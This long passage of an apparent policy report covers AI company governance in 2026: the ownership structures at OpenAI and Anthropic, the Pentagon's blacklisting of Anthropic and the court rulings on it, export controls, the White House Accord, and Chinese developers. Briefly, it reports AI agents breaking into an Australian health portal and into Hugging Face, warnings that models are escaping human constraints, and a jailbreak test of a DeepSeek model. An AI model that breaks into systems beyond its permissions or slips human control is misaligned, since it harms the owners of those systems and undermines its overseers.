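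Several later events fit this account. OpenAI abolished its profit caps when it wanted more capital. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In each case the people with money or ownership got most of what they wanted. OpenAI's was the only case in which an outside body had the power to stop them.

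OpenAI is also the best counterexample to the claim that financial interests always prevail. Under the plan of December 2024, its nonprofit would have lost control of the business. By October 2025, the nonprofit had kept that control and gained a written power to halt releases, although this took intervention by two state governments. Their attorneys general had a legal reason to intervene because OpenAI began as a charity, whereas an ordinary company could have reorganised itself without asking them.

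Anthropic's listing poses a different problem for the theory, because the company raised a record sum while giving the new investors almost no say. They wanted the shares badly enough to accept those terms. The company could still drift under pressure from its founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock and could lose much of its value in a long slowdown. It would also have less power to dictate terms if it needed new capital after a bad year.

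### Powers on paper and powers in use

These structures have changed who sits on boards and who controls a company. It is much harder to find a case in which they changed how fast a developer scaled, what safeguards it applied or whether it paused.

| Power | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit can remove the chief executive | Used in November 2023 and reversed within days |
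| The attorneys general can challenge changes to OpenAI's structure | OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's trust can elect directors | Used several times since 2024 |
| Anthropic's trust can remove directors | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust | None publicly known |
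| Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders | Used repeatedly, including against proposals for equal voting rights |

A safety committee's power to stop a model may have an effect even if the committee has never used it. An executive who expects the committee to object may order more tests before asking for approval. But an executive might equally expect the committee to give way. Neither possibility leaves much of a public record, so the absence of a confrontation is weak evidence for either.

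The people who hold these powers also have to consider the consequences of using them. If Anthropic's trust had its directors dismiss Amodei, it would need a successor the researchers would work for, and the founders and employees might vote to overrule it. OpenAI's Foundation does not face such a vote, but OpenAI's employees could still leave for a competitor, as they threatened to do in 2023.

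## The US government as customer, partner and authority over AI companies

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, but that does not protect them from the US government, which buys the company's models, grants its staff security clearances and can forbid it to serve foreigners. American officials and AI developers bargained, clashed or worked together in six publicly known episodes from 2026.

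| Episode | What officials wanted | Tool | What the companies did | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude, from February | An end to Anthropic's last two restrictions | Contract terms, then a blacklisting | Anthropic refused; rivals signed | The Pentagon bars Claude; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Mythos, April | Access to a model that finds software flaws | None known | Anthropic held it back from the public and briefed officials | Agencies reportedly use it |
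| Foreign users, June | No foreign access without a licence | Export controls | Anthropic switched off two models for everyone | Newer models are on general sale |
| National Security Agency, June | Help with cyber operations | Not public | Anthropic reportedly sent about six engineers | Unknown |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary agreement | Six companies accepted deadlines | First deadline on 31 December |
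| Cryptography, December | A pause in research | Request | OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings | No pause announced |

### Four legal tools

The simplest tool is procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. An agency can insist on certain terms, and a supplier that dislikes them can turn down the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department on 9 January 2026 to require "any lawful use" in every contract through which it buys AI. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

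A supply-chain designation bars a company from government work as a security risk, and two laws allow it. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010, when it feared attacks on military networks through global technology suppliers. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The exclusion applies only to certain sensitive military systems, so the secretary cannot use it to stop other agencies from buying the product or contractors from using it in unrelated work.

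The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes a designation under it as broader than one under the older law, and Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the 2018 law rarely used.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. They can apply inside the United States too, because American rules count sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

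The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put orders for national defence ahead of other work. It is unsettled whether this power includes making a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions. The Act is the only one of the four tools that could force a company to supply something, while the others let officials withhold money or cut off customers.

### Anthropic's two restrictions on military use

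American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block prohibited uses. While the ban was in place, the Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

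The dispute began that autumn, when the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which meant treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

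Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that needed time to switch six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies started removing Claude the same day. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about contract wording and said they were "very close".

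### Two courts, two answers

The department had used both supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it.

The department's main justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once the military had installed them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department could buy its AI from any company it chose.

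The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the 2018 law and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

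Katsas's worry is harder to dismiss than the idea of a remote shutdown, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training and a customer's tests may not reveal everything. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on similar grounds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But every developer has this influence over its models, and the department had been content with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. Amodei had also offered to help the military move to another supplier. These facts support a decision to stop buying Claude better than a finding that Anthropic might sabotage it.

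For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from military work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

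### What rivals accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

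That qualification could matter a great deal because no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Democratic senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The company also says its models will run only in the cloud, which it considers unsuitable for fully autonomous weapons, and that its own security-cleared staff will be involved. On 2 March it added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

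OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had in one respect, because it runs the safety software around its models and can update it. Anthropic had only a written promise. If officials had mainly feared a supplier interfering with a working system, OpenAI's terms should have worried them more. They probably objected more to a company deciding for itself which lawful uses to forbid and saying so publicly.

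OpenAI told the government it should not designate Anthropic a risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. But Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

Their employers took the work anyway. On 1 May the department announced agreements to use the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it customers but probably changed little about what the military could do with AI, except in tasks where Claude was clearly better than the alternatives.

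### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, which the company held back from general release in April 2026. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the model as able to find more than ten thousand flaws in networks previously thought highly secure. Whoever finds such flaws can repair them or use them to break in.

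Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsider could use Mythos. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model to defend against cyberattacks, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to press reports from about that time, cited in Lin's ruling, the White House budget office was drawing up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it.

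The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so part of the department was reportedly adopting a model from a company that the department's head had called a security risk. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Anthropic itself seems to have decided the timing of the release. There is no public evidence that officials ordered the delay or chose the first users.

Goldstein also mentions a report from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. This is a second-hand account of secret work, so the details may be wrong. If the report is right, the placement did not obviously cross either of Anthropic's lines, since its military rules already allowed offensive cyber operations. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also provides for engineers to work alongside officials, but as of March it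 excluded the NSA unless the two sides signed a new agreement.

Such engineers give each side some leverage over the other. An agency that builds its operations around a few people who know how to get the most from a model may struggle without them. But the engineers need security clearances, which the government can withdraw. Secrecy rules may also prevent them from telling their colleagues what they have seen, so a company could have staff inside an agency and still know little about how the agency uses its model.

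### An export order that switched off two models

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States, use its two most advanced models. Goldstein writes that the order came late on a Friday afternoon and cited undefined national security concerns. Woodward and Rogoyski link it to fears about what the models could do in a cyberattack. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

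This was the government's most forceful act in the six episodes. In 2025 the administration had declined to enforce a general rule on exports of model weights. A year later its order to a single company interrupted that company's sales worldwide. Officials may not have intended the full effect, since they had demanded licences for foreigners but Americans lost access to the models too. Either they did not know how Anthropic identified its customers, or they accepted that result.

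The order did not lead to a lasting ban. A note from the same month by the law firm Mayer Brown, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, reports that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. By 9 November Anthropic had made a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available. It is unclear what, if anything, the company offered in return for permission. The order changed how Anthropic builds its models if the company agreed to stronger safeguards, but only delayed some sales if officials simply relented.

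### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord of 29 September 2026 has an odd name because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term and gave it the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

Executives signed the Accord at a White House lunch for about 20 industry leaders and investors, among them Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the signatories called the Accord "morally binding". The agreement encourages companies to apply internal controls while training models, to appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI systems, and to hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board.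 No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory problems. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

On 3 December Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the common audit standard is due. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but Microsoft is not one of the six.

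One public statement about the Accord called incident reporting "not optional". Unless an outside body receives the reports and can punish a company that fails to file them, reporting is an expectation, not a legal duty. A company that didn't report might still face consequences, for example when it next wanted a government contract. If it had publicly promised to report, it could also face a claim that it had misled customers.

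Görgen objects that the Accord leaves supervision to companies that had just failed to contain their own systems. For example, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting since July to plan their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the developers would have to create it without the government.

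Görgen's criticism is fair with regard to enforcement. But safety teams and regular audits would create records that a later law could require companies to hand over, so the Accord could make stricter rules easier to introduce. That depends on what the auditors may examine, which the standards due in January should make clearer.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages as well as state secrets, and told the government. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks foreign codes, and both jobs give it reason to want such knowledge early and to keep others from getting it.

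In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Restricting access partly meets the agency's reported wishes, but the companies might have done it without being asked.

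The request covered only one field of research, and officials have rejected calls for a general pause. It still tested willingness to pause, because two competitors were considering it at the same time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The same objection follows from the race models, and it is strongest when a rival could make the discovery independently, as was the case here.

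### People who move between government and developers

Mills expected people to move most often between organisations whose interests overlapped, and several people have made such moves in AI. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he stepped down as director of the NSA. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy. Michael Kratsios moved in the other direction, leaving the data company Scale AI to become President Trump's science adviser. Paul Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, and then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

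Some people have held roles in government and at an AI company at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Musk led the administration's cost-cutting programme in early 2025 while he owned xAI.

Many of these moves have an innocent explanation, because agencies need people who understand the models and companies need people who know how clearances and defence contracts work. The moves may still make officials more sympathetic to an industry that might one day employ them. But the contacts have not reliably led to agreement. Anthropic had hired a former White House official and still ended up on a blacklist, perhaps because his connections were to the previous administration.

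### Agreements that leave no public trace

The six episodes are not a fair sample, so they can't be used to calculate how often developers give way. A company that refuses a demand may end up in court, where its emails become public. There is little evidence for outsiders to find when a company agrees to a demand in a private meeting, or when officials drop one because a company objects. Anthropic is also involved in all six episodes, and it is unusually outspoken.

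Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of the eight military agreements announced in May. She also asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that his department had not offered Anthropic, and whether talks with other developers had failed. She said the department had told Congress almost nothing except that it could put the technology to any "lawful operational use". Without the full terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the other developers gave up restrictions like Anthropic's or kept similar ones in different words. If they kept similar ones, Anthropic's public stance probably mattered more in the dispute than the restrictions did.

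Even the best-documented episode has gaps in its record. Lin's account of the facts relies on papers the government chose to file and on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not contradict. She noted, for instance, that the papers do not explain why an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Classified evidence about that operation could make either side look better.

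### Whether the state commands the companies or depends on them

The export order and the blacklisting suggest that the state commands AI companies, but it also seems to depend on them. In the cases of Mythos, the engineers at the NSA and the cryptographic findings, a developer had knowledge or skill that officials wanted. Emerson's rule from resource dependence theory helps explain how both can be true, because it holds that power depends on how easily each side could replace the other.

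The Pentagon replaced Anthropic fairly easily. Nine weeks after the blacklisting, it had eight suppliers for its classified networks, so for most purposes it did not need any single developer. It had much less choice when only one company's model could do something, as was apparently the case with Mythos in April. Such leads have tended to last only months, so the government depends most on a particular company just after that company pulls ahead, though its dependence on the leading developers as a group lasts longer.

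Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and in May 2026, with the designation still in dispute, investors put $65 billion into the company. Hegseth's boycott of contractors mattered more than the lost contract because it threatened Anthropic's other customers. A company has no substitute for an export licence, because only one government can issue it. This explains why Anthropic could fight the Pentagon for months but switched off its models when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict them.

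Government agencies also dealt with Anthropic in different ways, although both readings treat the government as a single actor. In June the Pentagon was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk, the Commerce Department was keeping the company's models from foreigners, and the NSA was reportedly working with Anthropic's engineers. A developer that has lost one agency's support can seek it from another, but it can also face incompatible demands from different agencies.

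The government was better at stopping companies than at directing them. It could exclude Anthropic from military work and interrupt its sales, but it did not get the company to accept the new contract terms, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It used its strongest powers to control who could use the models and for what, but relied on a voluntary agreement for safeguards. In none of the six episodes is it known to have ordered a developer to scale up more slowly. Officials could legally have used their powers differently, for example by making safety tests a condition of an export licence.

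## Chinese AI developers as a comparison

Much of the pressure on American developers comes from investors, compute contracts and a government that can change at the next election. If those conditions explain why no company slows down, developers under different conditions should choose differently. China has the only other large group of companies near the frontier, and its ruling party does not face competitive elections.

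### How the party-state can influence a developer

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to support it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, the party organisation's formal role is to promote party policy and watch over compliance with the law. This role gives the Party a channel for information and advice, but no formal right to make decisions.

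A special management share, often called a golden share, gives the state more direct influence. A state fund buys about 1 percent of a company or subsidiary and gets a seat on its board, sometimes with a veto over content. In January 2023 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took such a stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. The stake concerned online content, not Alibaba's Qwen models.

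Since August 2023, developers have had to register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Registration gives officials power over releases and some safeguards. It does not cover models that a company only trains and uses internally, so it does not limit scaling.

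Officials also advise companies on which chips to buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such advice may never be published as a rule, but companies have reason to follow it because they may later need the same regulator's approval for something else.

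Other controls keep skilled people and technology in the country. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that China has restricted foreign travel since early 2026 for leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes a broader rule, in force since 15 September, that lets officials stop people from leaving on suspicion of breaking technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial security. Chinese researchers can still move to a domestic rival, but they are less able to threaten to leave for an American one.

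The Chinese government can also undo foreign takeovers, as it did when it made Meta reverse its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) describes rules from June that allow national security reviews of overseas investments and of sending experts abroad to train others. In October two ministries proposed banning or restricting the export of 40 more technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 23 of these in AI.

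### DeepSeek and its new state shareholders

DeepSeek is the best test of whether investors cause the rush to scale, because it had no outside investors for most of its history. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that it first took outside money in June 2026. By then it had spent years training models close to the frontier, with no shareholders who needed a return and little revenue from customers.

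Liang stayed in charge by supplying about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in that first funding round himself. Many people had expected a state chip fund to lead it. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent.

State investors played a larger part in the second round, in October. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), with 27 percent coming from state investors such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, up from 2 percent in the first round. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest backers. Company records show that the second-round investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*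 (2026). If stakes are proportional to the amounts invested, state investors own about 5 percent of the company across both rounds.

That stake is small for China, where state-linked investors supplied over 90 percent of private equity capital in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). It is also close to what the US government has discussed. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pushed leading American developers to consider placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle that the government chooses. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek's state investors received any special rights with their shares.

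Official advice about chips seems to have affected DeepSeek more than state money did. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. This delayed the release, which officials apparently had not intended. DeepSeek still needs Nvidia's products, whose rising price was one reason it doubled its fundraising target in 2026.

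### Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has a financial tie to Alibaba much like those between American developers and cloud companies. Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024 put its stake in Moonshot at about 36 percent, although later funding rounds have probably reduced it. Alibaba also rents out computing and develops Qwen, a competitor to Kimi, so its position resembles Google's with Anthropic. The state acts on Moonshot mainly as a regulator. In September 2026, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA, the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

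Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of senior managers nominates a majority of its directors. Like Anthropic's founders, these managers have far more control than their shares would give them. That control did not prevent regulators from stopping the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech shortly before. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic also followed public disagreement, but Anthropic sued the government and won part of its case, while Ant negotiated with its regulators and reorganised its business.

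Zhipu, also called Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had invested the year before. By June its market value was $95 billion, more than DeepSeek's. Zhipu therefore answers to public shareholders and local governments, while DeepSeek has a dominant founder. Both companies nevertheless aim to build much more capable models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

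In these cases, founders and managers remain in charge of research. Officials have influenced which chips companies use, who may travel and who may buy a company, but there is no public case of officials ordering any of the four companies to train a larger model or to stop training one.

### The five choices in both countries

| Choice | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of scaling | As fast as money, electricity and chips allow | As fast as money and a much smaller supply of chips allow |
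| Timing of release | Companies decide; government testing is mostly voluntary | Companies decide, but must register public services first |
| Safeguards | Mostly company policy | Content controls required by law; few published tests for severe risks |
| Permitted customers and uses | Companies set terms and sometimes fight over them | Open weights leave developers little control over users |
| Willingness to pause | No general pause | No general pause |

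The two groups are most alike in how they scale and in their failure to pause. Chinese developers move more slowly, but mainly because they have too few chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper supporting stricter export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers also have less money. Anthropic's funding round in May, for example, was about four times the size of DeepSeek's in October. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, which could delay Kimi K4 until 2027. American export officials may therefore influence the pace of Chinese AI more than Chinese officials do.

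Safeguards differ more. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick to get around the restrictions on a DeepSeek model from that year, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. That gap is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic competes with these companies and the result concerns one older model. Chinese law has made developers put effort into political content, while American companies have worked more on stopping their models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

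No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its government over military use, as Anthropic did. According to Anthropic's paper, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. They would not have needed DeepSeek's agreement, because anyone can download its models.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

The two countries differ most clearly in the release of open weights. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. But by September Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the full weights of new leading models (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3), according to Zhou.

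Chinese officials approve of releasing models openly. In *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (张, 2026) presents DeepSeek and Qwen as a Chinese contribution to poorer countries. Developers also argue that openness helps security because defenders can inspect and adapt an open model, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Attackers can also inspect and adapt an open model, and they can remove its safeguards.

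Commercial incentives probably explain Chinese developers' open-weight releases better than state approval does. A company that is behind can win users by giving away what the leaders sell, and customers who run a model on their own machines don't use up the developer's scarce chips. American and Chinese companies have both released open weights when it suited them. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, while Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed.

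It is odd that the Chinese government restricts AI engineers' travel but lets their companies publish model weights. Officials may think the ability to build the next model matters more than any one set of weights. If Chinese developers took the lead, both they and the government would have stronger reasons to stop publishing.

### What Chinese officials say about losing control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers this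 the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers read it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy.

The warning is one sentence in a long passage that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommends laws, monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and firm safety limits, but also room for industry to experiment. Such laws could cover training as well as release, which the registration rules do not, but the essay gives no details. Qing Yuan suggests that international cooperation start with easier subjects such as disaster relief and public health, and does not propose slowing down. In July the journal's website had published Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong concluded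 that countries should govern AI faster while they continue to develop it.

Chinese officials also care about political control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. A government with that fear has its own reason to restrain AI, but it might accept a dangerous model that complied with its political rules.

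### Whether Americans overstate Chinese racing

American developers and officials often cite China as a reason not to slow down, so it matters whether they describe it accurately. Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about this for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Sheehan, said that Xi Jinping values AI mainly for how it can help other industries. The government's biggest AI policy of recent years, "AI+", aims to put AI to use in fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. Sheehan also doubts Bessent's claim that China would gain permanent dominance if it reached superintelligence first, though he thinks the US and China face a real prisoner's dilemma.

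Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also accused the US government of exaggerating, in his case the influence of Chinese models. Caixin (财新网, 2026) reports in *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* that the Treasury threatened sanctions against such models in July without publishing specific evidence, and that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed a ban. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and many start-ups benefit from cheap models, so they are not neutral either.

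Chinese companies' statements about themselves are better evidence of racing. Liang's remarks to investors were private until someone leaked them, so he probably didn't make them to impress the public. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take artificial general intelligence more seriously than most people believe. He also described them as fast followers that expect American developers to solve the hard safety problems first.

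People who disagree about whether China is racing to build advanced AI are partly talking about different things. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people, but there is little public evidence that the state is running a crash programme to get there before the United States. The claim that "China is racing" is therefore fair for some companies but much less well supported for the government. If Chinese developers do depend on American advances, a slowdown in the United States would also leave them with fewer advances to follow. They would catch up, but might then advance more slowly than they do now.

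### How much two countries can show

DeepSeek's history is fairly strong evidence that a developer can scale aggressively without pressure from shareholders. The wider comparison between China and the United States is weaker evidence because the two countries are not independent cases. Chinese developers use American chips, study American models and compete for some of the same customers, so they may make similar choices because they copy or fear their American rivals.

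The public record on Chinese developers is also limited, with no equivalent of the FTC's study of cloud contracts or the private emails from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Much of what outsiders know about the travel limits, chip advice and funding rounds comes from anonymous sources. Company records show who owns shares but not what officials say to founders. A Chinese developer could have delayed a model at the government's request, or refused a request, without outsiders finding out.

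## Statistical studies of how much leaders matter

A company's profit may rise after a new chief executive arrives because the economy is recovering, demand has grown throughout the industry, or the company has always done better than its rivals. Researchers have to remove the influence of these other causes to measure the leader effect, which is the part of an organisation's results that is due to who leads it.

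### Dividing up the differences in profit

The best-known early study, published in 1972 by the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor, followed 167 large American companies in 13 industries over 20 years. Chief executives accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in profit margins, while industry and company together accounted for about half. Many readers concluded that leaders matter little, but Thomas (1988), who studied large British retailers, argued that such research had consistently shown the opposite.

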